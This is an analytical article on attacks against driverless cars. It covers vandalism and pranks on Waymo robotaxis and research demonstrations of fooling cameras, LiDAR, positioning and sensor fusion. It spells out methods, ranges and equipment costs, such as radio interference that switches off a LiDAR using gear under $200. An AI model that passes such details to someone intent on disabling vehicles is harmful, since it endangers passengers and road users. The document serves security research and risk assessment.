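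The participants used the app as any customer would and didn't break into anything, though Hong presents the episode as a warning about cybersecurity. If all 50 paid the $5 fee, the prank cost them about $250 in total. They needed no equipment beyond their phones. Unlike coning, the prank required dozens of people to gather in one place at the same time, and Waymo had a payment account for each of them.

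### Slashed tyres and burned cars

People were attacking Waymo's vehicles long before the company had a large driverless service. The New York Times counted at least 21 attacks in the two years to December 2018 in Chandler, a Phoenix suburb where Waymo was testing its vans. People slashed tyres and threw rocks, often while a Waymo employee was at the wheel, so having a driver did not reliably prevent such attacks. Police reports released in 2021 also describe Phoenix-area residents throwing eggs at the test vehicles (The Truth About Cars, *Not Everyone in Arizona Is a Fan of Waymo's Self-Driving Vans*, 2021).

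The San Francisco District Attorney's Office charged one defendant with vandalising Waymos on 17 occasions between 24 and 26 June 2024. KQED reported the case as a series of tyre slashings. Each count alleges more than $400 of damage, for a total of more than $6,800 over three days. The cars' cameras recorded every incident. The defendant pleaded not guilty.

The man accused of putting a cone on a Waymo's sensors in July 2025 also faces charges over later attacks that were not aimed at stopping a car. CBS News reports that, according to the criminal complaint, he damaged the tyres and a mirror of one Waymo on 29 July, and the top sensor and a wiper of another half an hour later. The following week he allegedly climbed onto a third, with a passenger inside, and stamped on the windscreen until it caved in. Prosecutors say he was on release at the time in other cases, one of which also involved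 damage to a Waymo. Three of the four new counts allege more than $400 of damage.

Fire causes the most expensive damage of any form of attack. In February 2024 a Waymo stopped in a crowded street in San Francisco's Chinatown during Lunar New Year celebrations, so the crowd did not have to catch it or force it to stop. People surrounded and vandalised the car, and somebody threw a firework inside, which set it alight. The car had no passengers, and nobody was hurt. Fortune magazine could not say whether the crowd resented robotaxis or the celebrations had got out of hand.

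In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people burned several Waymos near City Hall. At least six were vandalised, and protesters used some as barricades, according to Hoodline. Waymo suspended its service across the region. The motive is again uncertain, because the cars may just have been nearby when the protests escalated. Fortune (2025) cites analysts who value each car at $150,000 to $200,000. The highest estimate for the Denver eggings was $2,000 per vehicle, so one burned car costs at least as much as 75 eggings.

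### What the incident records leave out

Waymo probably has the best data on these attacks because its cars carry cameras, but outsiders see only part of it. In Denver, Waymo reported seven of about 30 incidents to the police, so a count based on those reports would miss roughly three-quarters of the incidents. Court records give more detail about dates and damage, but they exist only where prosecutors bring a case, and Denver prosecutors have not brought one.

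Nobody appears to publish a national count of attacks on driverless cars. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles, but this doesn't cover attacks that cause no crash, such as putting a cone on the bonnet or throwing an egg at the windscreen.

News reports fill some of the gap, but only when somebody has a reason to tell the story. Safe Street Rebel wanted publicity and posted its own video. Walz kept quiet for three months about a prank that had closed two blocks to Waymo's customers overnight, and the public had no account of it until then. News outlets cover fires nationally but may not report at all on a car that waits ten minutes behind a cone.

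Details also change as outlets repeat each other. The Denver police report has about 30 incidents, which became "more than 30" in Jalopnik's headline. Tangermann writes that the man egged Waymos seven times in October alone, while other accounts say Waymo reported seven incidents to the police, in a report dated October. Someone compiling a database from these articles could easily count the same eggings twice.

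Calculating an attack rate requires the number of attacks and the amount of driving for the same place and period. In Denver, about 30 incidents in 12 weeks, with 100 cars in service, would be roughly one for every 40 weeks that a car spent on the road. But police attribute all 30 to the same man. If he stopped, the rate would fall to zero, and it can't be used to estimate the risk in a city where nobody is repeatedly attacking the cars. The 17 incidents in San Francisco in June 2024 present the same problem, because prosecutors attribute all of them to one person over three days.

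Trends are just as hard to judge. Waymo's fleet has grown from just over 2,000 cars in October 2025 to around 4,000 now, so the number of attacks could double without any one car becoming more likely to be attacked. These reports also don't show whether robotaxis are attacked more often than ordinary taxis, whose drivers also face assault and vandalism.

To calculate a useful rate of attacks, researchers would need operators to publish every deliberate obstruction and act of damage, including those that cost nothing to repair, and the miles driven in each city. They would also need to know which incidents involved the same suspect, because repeated attacks by one person call for a different response than attacks by many people.

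## What researchers have shown they can do

People who block or damage driverless cars rarely record how often they succeed, but researchers repeat each attack and publish the results. Their attacks are expert demonstrations, developed and tested by specialists, usually on their own equipment or a test track. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, published from 2019 onwards, of attacks on driverless cars' sensors and the software behind them. In 41 of these studies, the attack changed what a sensor took in, for example with a sticker, a laser or a radio signal. Most of the teams used recorded data or simulations, and only some tried their attack physically.

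A 90% success rate may therefore be the share of video frames, simulated drives or printed signs for which an attack worked, which is different from the chance of making a robotaxi crash.

### Altered signs and road markings

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to cause errors in image-recognition software. In a white-box attack, researchers can keep adjusting the pattern until the wrong label gets the highest score. But a pattern that works in one photograph often fails when the camera moves, the light changes or a printer alters the colours.

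In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would fool a sign-reading program in many photographs of a stop sign, from different distances and angles. They limited the pattern to shapes that resemble graffiti and colours a printer can reproduce. They had full knowledge of the two programs they attacked because they had built both. The main one recognised 17 common American signs and classified 91% of its test images correctly.

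When the team put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, this program read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign from all 15 camera positions, which were up to 40 feet (12 metres) away. Another sticker design worked from only 10 of the 15. The team also filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car, driving towards it from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 mph, and checked every tenth video frame. The program misread the stop sign as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of these frames. Frames from the same drive look much alike, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of separate drives.

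A car's software also has to find the sign in a picture before reading it. Eykholt's team skipped this step by cropping each picture to the sign by hand. When they cropped less exactly, the share of pictures misread as a speed limit fell to 70% on average. In response to an early version of their work, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) tested detectors, which are programs that both find and label objects, and reported that the altered signs did not fool them. Eykholt's team had shared its data for that test, and by December 2017 the team had adapted its method to fool one detector.

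Two years later, in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) fooled a commercial car's sign reader without access to its software. They relied on transfer, in which signs made to fool one program also fool another. They used a program of their own to compute altered speed-limit signs, then showed about 1,500 of them on a television to a camera connected to a different program. About 100 fooled this second program from more than 90% of the viewing angles. The team printed some of these at full size, placed them round a test track in Israel's Negev desert and drove past at 30 to 70 km/h (19 to 43 mph).

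Around 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and they did so on almost every lap. The team counted a sign as successful if the car reported the false limit they had chosen or if its sign reader froze for about a minute, which nobody had expected.

The 40% success rate applies only to signs that had already passed two rounds of selection. Even if the team had printed all of the roughly 100 candidates and 40 had worked, that would be less than 3% of the 1,500 designs, although some of the discarded ones might have worked too. The test recorded only which speed limit the car reported, so it does not show that the car would have driven at the wrong speed. The team tested only one car, and a later, larger test of commercial sign readers found much lower success rates overall.

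Road markings can be a more dangerous target than signs because a mistake about the lane changes where the car steers. In 2019, researchers at the Chinese company Tencent placed stickers on a road, and Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, mistook them for a lane line. Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) say in *Dirty Road Can Attack* that Autopilot followed the false line, but on a road with no real lane lines. Morgulis and colleagues write that nobody had yet demonstrated the trick in real driving conditions.

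Sato's team attacked OpenPilot on roads with normal lane lines. OpenPilot is an open-source driver-assistance system that owners can add to an ordinary car. The team computed dirt-like patterns for a road patch to make the lane appear to bend. Because the car limits how fast the steering can turn, misreading one camera frame at 45 mph would shift the car by at most 0.3 millimetres. The pattern must therefore keep working as the car turns and the camera's view changes, so the team had to predict those views.

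The attack counted as successful if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, the average time a driver takes to react. This meant moving the car 0.735 metres sideways on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. Across 80 scenarios taken from recorded drives, the attack succeeded at least 97.5% of the time and took about 0.9 seconds or less on average. In a simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run. The simulated patch was 5.4 metres wide and 70 metres long, a large area to cover on a public road, but a version made of eight smaller pieces succeeded in 93.8% of cases.

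The team also ran OpenPilot in a real Toyota Camry, on a dead-end road at 45 km/h (28 mph). The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all 10 attacked runs and in none of the 10 normal ones. Its automatic emergency braking never engaged. The collision warning sounded in five runs, on average less than half a second before impact.

In these runs, the researchers fed the error directly into the lane-detection software rather than putting a patch on the road. They tested a printed patch separately, at miniature scale. The Camry runs are good evidence that such an error would cause a crash, but they do not show that a full-size patch would produce the error. The team had full knowledge of OpenPilot and could not test closed systems such as Tesla's. They suggest that LiDAR or a detailed map could expose a false lane, and robotaxis such as Waymo's have both.

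### Light aimed at cameras

Attackers can use projected light to change what a camera sees without leaving anything on the sign or the road. Khan and colleagues' review of 20 attack methods includes projecting false images onto traffic signs. In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested projections on commercial products. A Tesla Model X treated a flat image of a person as real, and a Mobileye 630, a warning system that owners add to existing cars, accepted projected road signs. A LiDAR would be harder to fool this way because it would measure the distance to the road or wall behind the image and detect nothing shaped like a person.

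Flashing lights can hide a real vehicle from a detector. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) wanted to explain 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. In *PaniCar*, they filmed emergency lights with the cameras of seven driver-assistance products, including a Tesla Model 3, and ran the footage through four open-source detectors.

A detector reports an object only if its confidence score is above a threshold. In a 30-second video from the Tesla's camera, the scores for a parked Honda stayed above 0.9 while its emergency lights were off. Once the lights were flashing, the scores fluctuated, falling below 0.4 with three of the detectors. In one pair of images, the score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. The cause was flare, which is bright light scattering inside the lens and changing the tones of the picture. The problem arose mainly in the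 dark, and adding a tracker did not solve it.

This attack is closer to a street attack than the others, because nobody has to compute a pattern or aim a beam. But Feldman and colleagues did not have the detectors that Tesla and the other makers use, so the real cars might do better on the same footage. Driver distraction had also been identified as a main cause of the crashes. When the team reported its findings, the US regulator NHTSA replied that it knew of some systems that "have not responded appropriately when emergency flashing lights were present". Tesla said that its reward scheme for reporting flaws did not cover adversarial changes to a car's surroundings.

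### Lasers aimed at LiDAR

In the first laser attacks on LiDAR, researchers copied the sensor's pulses. They replayed the pulses from another position and made real objects seem nearer or further away, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). Another survey, *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020), dates this work to 2015 and describes its cost as low.

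Making a car's software report a vehicle that isn't there is harder, because a few stray lidar points do not look like one. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) found that the object-recognition step hindered simple spoofing. The researchers then used their full knowledge of Baidu's Apollo software to compute where to place the false points. The software reported an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead of the car, close enough to call for an emergency stop at city speeds. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* gives the claimed success rate as 75%. The effect on the car's driving was shown only in Baidu's simulator, not on a road.

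Attackers have since gained much more control over the sensor. In 2020, the limit was about 200 stable false points on a Velodyne VLP-16, according to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 2024 study, *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* by Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, altered 99% of the points across 83 degrees of the sensor's view.

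The 2024 study also introduced a way to erase real objects from the LiDAR's view. The attacker fires pulses at the sensor much faster than the sensor fires its own, and the noise drowns out the true echoes. This can remove nearly all the real points across 80 degrees, which is more than enough to hide a pedestrian.

Many newer LiDARs vary the timing of their pulses at random, which makes it hard for an attacker to send a false echo at the right moment. *Navigating Threats* compares nine LiDARs and lists random timing for five of the six newer models but none of the three older ones. The VLP-16, on which researchers have tested many of these attacks, dates from 2016 and does not have random timing.

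Flooding does not depend on predicting the timing. Researchers disagree about how well newer sensors resist it. Nagata and colleagues see promise in giving each pulse a signature that the sensor can recognise, but *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) argues that existing measures do not prevent serious failures such as failing to detect pedestrians.

Researchers have also hidden objects from a LiDAR without using a laser. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* reports that one team hid a whole vehicle from the LiDAR software in 80% of cases by placing a specially designed object on its roof. Others have used mirrors to divert the sensor's pulses.

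### Radio waves aimed at LiDAR

*PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) shows that radio waves can disrupt LiDARs. The wiring inside a LiDAR can act as an unintended aerial, so a strong signal nearby may disturb the circuit that receives the echoes or the sensors that monitor the device. In tests on five commercial LiDARs, the team shifted measured distances by up to 10 centimetres, erased points, added false ones and switched the LiDAR off.

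Like coning, switching the sensor off exploits a safety feature. A LiDAR may shut down when it detects a serious fault, partly because a laser stuck in one position could injure somebody's eyes. The radio signal makes the LiDAR detect a fault that does not exist, and it then stays off until somebody restarts it. The attack worked only within 30 centimetres of one model and 50 centimetres of another, which is close enough for an attacker to put a cone on a robotaxi's bonnet instead.

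Erasing lidar points worked from further away. The team drove a car carrying a VLP-16 sensor at less than 10 km/h (6 mph), for safety, and tried to hide the attackers' own car from the sensor. In one test, the attackers followed close behind the target for 40 metres. Over five runs, their car was missing from 436 of 500 frames (87.2%). In the other, they parked at the roadside while the target turned past them. Over five runs, their car was missing from 167 of 200 frames (83.5%), at distances of up to 4 metres.

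In the roadside test, the software still detected the hidden car in about one frame in six, which might be enough for a tracker to keep following it.

Jin and colleagues knew which LiDAR they were attacking but nothing about the detection software. That software used LiDAR data alone, so its results were not checked against camera images. The team did not test a commercial driverless car, and expects that a car's other sensors and safety checks would change the outcome. Laser attacks also have a much longer range than the radio-wave attack, more than 30 metres by the team's comparison, but radio waves need little aiming. In a stationary test, the attack still worked when the aerial pointed 35 degrees to one side of the LiDAR.

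These attacks cost more to develop than to repeat. The team needed high-end laboratory equipment to find out which signals affected each LiDAR. Once they knew, they reproduced three of the four effects on the VLP-16 with equipment costing less than $200, and all four with equipment costing about $2,300.

### Making a car misjudge its position

A driverless car finds its position partly by matching its latest LiDAR scan to a stored map or to earlier scans. An attacker who disrupts this matching could make the car drift out of its lane without creating a phantom obstacle. False GPS signals can also mislead a car about its position, but many driverless systems rely on LiDAR for centimetre-level accuracy.

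In *SLAMSpoof*, researchers attacked a small ground robot that navigated by LiDAR alone. They knew its route and which LiDAR it carried, but not which positioning program it used. They used a laser beside the route, which could track the robot from up to 50 metres away, to add a false wall to the LiDAR data or erase real points from it. The robot's position estimate was off by 2.8 to 8.4 metres, depending on the attack and the program. On a local road, an error of about 0.3 metres can take a car out of its lane.

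The size of the error depended heavily on the laser's location. When buildings surround the robot, enough real points remain outside the laser's reach to correct the estimate. In an open area, most of the useful points may lie in one direction, where a single laser can alter them all. In simulations of the erasing attack, the average error was 1.1 metres with the laser in random places and 14.1 metres with it in places the team had calculated to be vulnerable.

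The simulations were less reliable at predicting which attack was stronger. The false wall was stronger in simulation, but erasing points caused larger errors on the real robot. The equipment could add points to only 8 to 10 of the LiDAR's 32 layers, so the real wall was much less complete than the simulated one.

In a follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) targeted places where a fixed false wall usually fails. They changed the wall's shape and moved it towards and away from the target, so that small matching errors accumulated from scan to scan. They simulated lasers at 100 places along each of three courses, with three positioning programs, two of which also used motion sensors. The new attack caused a position error of at least 3 metres in 87.2% of cases, compared with 22.8% for a fixed wall.

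The team also reports a success rate of nearly 100% in a real building, where the target was a small rig with a VLP-16 lidar and a motion sensor. The 100 runs were repeated calculations on each recording with different random starting values, not 100 separate attacks. They show that the result does not depend on chance within the software.

Nagata and colleagues expect the attack to be less effective against newer LiDARs with random timing, because it requires knowing the sensor's scan pattern. They also propose a defence that compares the LiDAR's position estimate with data from the motion sensors and ignores the LiDAR when the two disagree. In simulations, 96% of its alarms were correct and it caught 97% of the errors. Waymo's cars already use motion sensors to work out their position, so such a check might not need new hardware.

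### Attacks on several sensors at once

An attacker could try to get past such checks by giving several sensors the same false information. Only six of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed tested attacks on sensor fusion itself. In one, specially designed objects misled the camera, LiDAR and radar together. Khan's team also simulated its own attack, which combined an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR points. The fusion software reported a phantom object with high confidence.

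This weakens the argument that extra sensors are enough to stop these attacks. But the simulation left out the practical problem of making two false signals agree in position and time on a moving car.

### The Jeep takeover of 2015

The attacks described so far require a person, a device or an altered object near the car. But in 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the mobile phone network. Andy Greenberg, a journalist who had agreed to be their test subject, was driving it on a highway in St Louis. In *Hackers Remotely Kill a Jeep on the Highway* (2015), Greenberg describes how the accelerator stopped working while the two men sat about 10 miles away.

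Miller and Valasek attacked the Jeep, an ordinary car with a driver, through its entertainment system, which they used to send commands to its other electronics. They did not deceive any sensors. The two specialists spent many months developing the attack, but they could then repeat it remotely on other cars with the same weakness. Fiat Chrysler, the maker, recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

In the cost formula, F was high, but n could have been very large and v very small, so the cost per use could have fallen further than that of a laser attack, which has to be set up again for every car. A fleet of similar, networked robotaxis could be exposed to the same kind of attack. A maker can close this kind of weakness with a software update, leaving the attacker's investment worth little, but no update can stop somebody from standing in front of a car.

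### How the test conditions compare

None of these demonstrations took place on a driverless service. The altered speed signs, the projected images and the Jeep takeover involved complete commercial cars, all with drivers. The emergency-light study used only the cameras from commercial products. Two attacks involved a full driving system. The 2019 laser attack affected Apollo in a simulator, and the road-patch team ran OpenPilot in a real car but put the error in by hand. The other LiDAR attacks targeted a sensor and one or two pieces of software, sometimes on a moving car or robot.

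| Demonstration | Tested on | Knowledge of the target's software | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign stickers, 2017 | The team's own sign-reading program | Full | From 76 m away, up to 20 mph; every tenth video frame | Misread in 84.8% of frames |
| Altered speed signs, 2019 | Sign reader of a commercial car | None | Test track, 30–70 km/h, several laps | About 40% of printed signs worked |
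| Road patch, 2020 | OpenPilot, on recorded drives | Full | 80 scenarios | At least 97.5% success |
| Lane error fed into software, 2020 | OpenPilot in a Toyota Camry | Full | 45 km/h, 10 runs, no patch on the road | 10 collisions with boxes |
| Emergency lights, 2025 | Footage from seven products' cameras | None of the makers' own software | Four open-source detectors, mainly in the dark | Confidence fell from above 0.9 to below 0.4 |
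| False obstacle by laser, 2019 | Apollo, in simulation | Full | Obstacle 2–8 m ahead | 75% success |
| Hiding a car by radio, 2024 | One LiDAR on a moving car | None, but LiDAR model known | Roadside, within 4 m, below 10 km/h, five runs | Hidden in 83.5% of 200 frames |
| Position attack by laser, 2025 | Ground robot using LiDAR alone | None, but route and LiDAR model known | Outdoors, up to 50 m away | Errors of 2.8–8.4 m |
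| Moving false wall, 2026 | Three positioning programs, in simulation | None, but route and LiDAR model known | 100 laser positions on each of three courses | 87.2% success |
| Moving false wall, 2026 | Small sensor rig | None, but route and LiDAR model known | Indoors, 100 reruns of each recording | Nearly 100% success |
| Remote takeover, 2015 | Commercial Jeep with a driver | Learned by taking the system apart | Highway, from about 10 miles away | Accelerator stopped working |

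## Why attacks that work in tests often fail on the road

Most published attacks on sign-reading software targeted programs that the researchers had built or downloaded. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried three of these attacks, all designed to stop a car from detecting a sign, on four recent car models from popular brands. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

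### Thirty combinations on four cars

The team used the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between programs in physical tests. One was RP2, the version of the stop-sign stickers that Eykholt's group adapted to fool detectors. Two other groups published SIB in 2019 and FTE in 2022. The FTE group had also reported fooling a commercial car, without naming the model.

None of the inventors had released their code, so Wang's team rebuilt the attacks from the papers and consulted the inventors. On research software, the rebuilt RP2 succeeded 60.5% of the time (63.5% in the original paper), SIB 84.5% (originally 60.5%) and FTE 98.7% (originally 98.8%). Flaws in the rebuilt attacks are therefore unlikely to explain the later failures.

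The team had no access to the cars' software, so it computed each attack on two freely available detectors and relied on the attacks also working on the cars. This gave six altered versions of each sign. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits and one recognised both, so there were five sign-reading functions and 30 combinations of function and altered sign. The researchers drove past each sign three times at 5 mph, on the roof of an empty car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the car's display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

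The overall success rate was 6.67% (2 out of 30), compared with an average of 51.6% against unfamiliar software in the original papers. FTE had the highest published rate, 89.8%, but failed on every car.

But the two attacks that worked, one version of RP2 and one of SIB, hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs. None of the altered speed-limit signs fooled that car. In its inventors' own tests, RP2 had succeeded only 18.9% of the time against unfamiliar software, so a major brand's product can be easier to fool than a research program.

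The 6.67% success rate applies to an attacker who picks a car and a design at random. An attacker who can rent the target car model and try all six designs beforehand needs only one that works. Two of the designs worked against one of the five functions.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign readers sold in the US in 2023. This estimate is generous, because it includes every car sold by five brands, but the team tested only one model from each of four brands.

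### Signs that the car remembers

Three of the four cars stored a sign they had detected until they had passed its location. The team parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. They then drove past the spot where the sign had been, and in every run the three cars responded as if it were still there. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

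This design makes sense for signs. A stop sign applies until the car reaches it, and a new speed limit applies only after the car has passed it, so the car should remember both even if a lorry briefly blocks the view. But the design also makes hiding a sign much harder. The car stores a sign after no more than a second of correct readings, so an altered sign has to go unread throughout the approach, whereas the software has to accept a false sign only once.

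Memory cannot explain all the failures, because the car without it resisted all six altered stop signs and the car that missed stop signs has it. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor. Another likely cause is that attacks built against one model often fail to transfer to another. Stored maps were not the reason, because no map would show a sign that researchers had just put up on the roof of a car park.

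### How memory changes the odds

Suppose the software reads the road n times as the car approaches a sign, and the attack succeeds at each reading with probability p, independently of the others. The chances of success over the whole approach are:

- hiding a real sign: pⁿ
- inventing a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of readings | Hiding, p = 0.9 | Inventing, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
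| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

If a car reads a sign 20 times and responds after a single detection, a pattern with a 90% chance of hiding the sign from each reading will usually fail, because the car will probably detect the sign at least once. For the same reason, a false sign with only a 10% chance of being detected in each reading will usually succeed.

Real readings are not independent, because successive frames look alike. If all 20 readings came out the same way, hiding attacks would succeed 90% of the time and inventing attacks 10%, the same as with a single reading. The true figures lie between these and the figures for independent readings. On the commercial cars, each combination of design and car gave the same result all three times, which suggests that success depended more on how well the design matched the car than on chance.

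Wang and colleagues use formulas that count chances to store the sign instead of single frames. Let d be the distance from which the car can normally read the sign, v its speed and t the shortest time it needs to store a sign. The car then has m = d/(v × t) chances. The team also divides the approach into k stretches of road and measures the share of frames in which the attack works in each, from f₁ to fₖ. SysHA is the resulting success rate for hiding attacks, and SysAA is the rate for "appearing" attacks, which invent a sign:

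SysHA = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)^(m/k)

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₖ)]^(m/k)

Both formulas still treat the m chances as independent, but they improve on a plain average by accounting for where along the road an attack fails. Suppose a pattern never works in the far half of the approach and always works in the near half. Its average over all frames is 50%, but SysHA is 0% because the car will read the real sign in the far half, and SysAA is 100% because the car will accept a false sign in the near half.

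At normal speeds, the team expects a car to have at least two to five chances to store a sign. With five chances and a 50% success rate at each, hiding a sign works 3% of the time and inventing one works 97% of the time.

The researchers then printed the attacks on stop signs and measured them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres. Each attack's inventors had designed it for a particular detector, with full knowledge of how that detector worked. The researchers tested the attack on that detector and on six other programs. The scores with memory are averages over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

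| Hiding attack | Intended detector: average over frames | Intended detector: with memory | Six other programs: average over frames | Six other programs: with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it works poorly on just one stretch of the approach. Against its intended detector, FTE worked in 74.5% of frames at 25 to 30 metres but in only 3.1% at 15 to 20 metres, where a car would almost certainly detect the sign. Surprisingly, the table shows that RP2 and FTE score higher with memory against the six other programs than against their intended detectors, because their success against the other programs varied less with distance.

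Memory can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. SIB includes one method for hiding stop signs from a detector and another for making it see stop signs that aren't there. Against the detector they were designed for, the hiding method worked in about three times as many frames as the other. With memory, however, the hiding method succeeds 45.1% of the time and the other 87.6%. Against the six other programs, the rates are 12.4% and 64.2%.

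If a car needs only one good reading to register a sign, there is little point in refining a false one. A more elaborate design for RP2's false stop sign raised its average success rate across frames from below 70% to above 80%, but when the car's memory was taken into account, the rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%. These high rates were calculated using research software and were not tested on the commercial cars, where Wang and colleagues tried only attacks that hide real signs.

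The low speed in the car park also made hiding the sign unusually hard. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but under five seconds at 25 mph. If the car had one chance per second to store the sign, and the attack blocked each chance 90% of the time, the sign would stay hidden about 10% of the time at 5 mph and about 60% at 25 mph. Some of the 28 failed combinations might therefore do better on a street.

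### What else an attack has to get past

An attack on a robotaxi must overcome more than sign memory. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers and drew diagrams of how an error caused by an attack would have to travel from the sensor to the car's movements, and under what conditions it would get through. The diagrams are based on expert judgement, not measurements. Two specialists drew each one independently and then settled their differences. Another 15 specialists each checked a diagram for a paper they had written or knew well, and they found few errors.

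Researchers have rarely tested their attacks against sensor fusion. Of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning in the review, only 4 were tested against it. The other 55 might still work on a car with several kinds of sensor, but their published success rates are weak evidence of how often they would.

Attacks also become less precise outside the laboratory. Weather, glare and passing traffic change what a sensor receives, and an outsider rarely knows the car's exact sensors or software. Some published attacks depend on other information an outsider is unlikely to have. In one, the attacker distorts the car's LiDAR picture with false GPS signals, but needs the car's own LiDAR data to calculate those signals.

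Many attacks have to keep working over several frames. A sign reader may accept a false sign after one clear frame, but a tracker can discard a car that appears in only one. Suppose a tracker needs five detections in a row before it accepts an object, and a phantom appears in 80% of frames. If the frames are independent, the phantom appears in all five frames of any given run only 33% of the time (0.8⁵). An attack that erases an object must cause more than a few missed detections, because the tracker keeps the object through short gaps. One team in the review tried to make software mispredict another car's path and found this much harder to sustain for six frames than to achieve in one.

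Phantom objects that appear close enough to make a car brake hard are also the hardest to create. A real car 5 metres away returns a dense cloud of LiDAR points and fills much of the camera image, so a convincing fake needs far more detail at that distance. Zhang and colleagues think it is difficult to create a phantom within 5 metres using a laser if the car has a modern LiDAR and robust detection software. Another team used a physical object to hide something from a LiDAR as close as 5 metres away, but the effect weakened as the distance shrank.

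Some errors are dangerous only in certain scenes, which the attacker must either set up or wait for. Missing a stop sign can cause a crash if another car is crossing the junction, but may do no harm if the junction is empty. An attack that makes the driverless car falsely predict that a neighbouring car is about to change lanes works only when there is a car nearby.

Researchers can also overlook safeguards if they test a simplified driving system. Many connect a detector, a tracker and a predictor and treat the result as a car's software. Baidu's Apollo is more complicated. Researchers have attacked its neural-network predictor, but Apollo uses that predictor only for nearby objects on roads without clear lane markings. Otherwise, it relies mainly on the lanes. In one published attack, objects placed around a parked car make the software predict that the car will move. According to Zhang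 and colleagues, Apollo would make no prediction for a parked car, so the attack would have no prediction to change.

### Attacks designed to get past fusion

A few researchers have designed attacks specifically to defeat sensor fusion. A camera shows an object's direction much better than its distance, so Hallyburton and colleagues place false LiDAR points in line with a real vehicle, where the camera image seems to match the false object. Cao and colleagues designed a physical object that both the camera and the LiDAR fail to detect. Shen and colleagues send false GPS signals when the car's other position data are weak, so that the combined estimate depends mostly on GPS and the car leaves the road.

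Fusion can therefore fail even when the attacker controls only one sensor. Khan and colleagues object that researchers often recommend fusion as a defence against a new attack without testing whether it would stop that attack.

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) tested what happens if the camera and LiDAR data both show the same false object. They copied cars and pedestrians from recorded drives and inserted them into 400 other scenes, adding both the picture and the matching LiDAR points. The software detected the phantom in the right place in 342 scenes, or 85.5%. The rate was 88% for cars and 83% for pedestrians.

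This test starts with nearly perfect false signals, which are the hardest part of the attack for a real attacker to produce. On the road, the two signals would have to match within a single LiDAR scan, which takes roughly a tenth of a second. Sunlight can also weaken the infrared image meant for the camera. The phantoms were 20 to 40 metres ahead, so most of them would not force an emergency stop at 25 mph. The result shows that the fusion software may accept two matching false signals, but not that an attacker could produce them on a street.

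More tests of this kind are appearing. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses recorded drives to test how eight simulated attacks on cameras and three on radar affect software that combines data from both sensors.

The later stages of the software can also make an error worse. Zhang and colleagues used recorded data to simulate an attack that switched the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle". After half a second, the tracker dropped the car and its history. It started a new track for the supposed motorcycle, but the new track was too short for the software to predict where the vehicle would go. The attacker did not have to hide the vehicle or choose a precise false position.

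### When simulations and physical tests agree

Attacks do not always weaken when researchers move from a computer to a real road. In *DisorientLiDAR*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked how a car finds its position from LiDAR scans. They identified the roadside objects that mattered most for matching one scan to another, then covered those objects with cloth that absorbs the LiDAR's light. They tested the attack on recorded drives, in the Autoware driving system and on a road, and describe the effect as "highly consistent" across all three.

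But the three tests measured different things. On the recorded drives, the team attacked three neural-network programs for matching scans. The most robust, GeoTransformer, accurately matched 94.4% of scan pairs without an attack and 78.9% under the strongest attack.

Autoware uses an older matching method without a neural network. Removing six regions from its LiDAR data shifted the car's estimated position by 0.28 metres and later by 0.5 metres, an error large enough to matter on a local road. After the car left the affected area, GPS helped the estimated path gradually return to normal.

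For the road test, the team returned to the neural-network programs and used its own vehicle, which had a much less detailed LiDAR. The team also assumed that GPS was unavailable. Covering a single region raised GeoTransformer's error between two scans from 0.13 to 5.95 metres. But the researchers had first searched for a place where the program was especially vulnerable and they would need to cover very little.

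Hiding the right objects made the position estimate worse in all the tests, but the largest error was 0.5 metres in Autoware and nearly 6 metres on the road. The road test is good evidence that the method works physically, but weak evidence of how it would affect a car that also has GPS. The attacker would need to know the car's route and have a copy of its positioning program, because each program relies on different objects. A camera could still detect the cloth.

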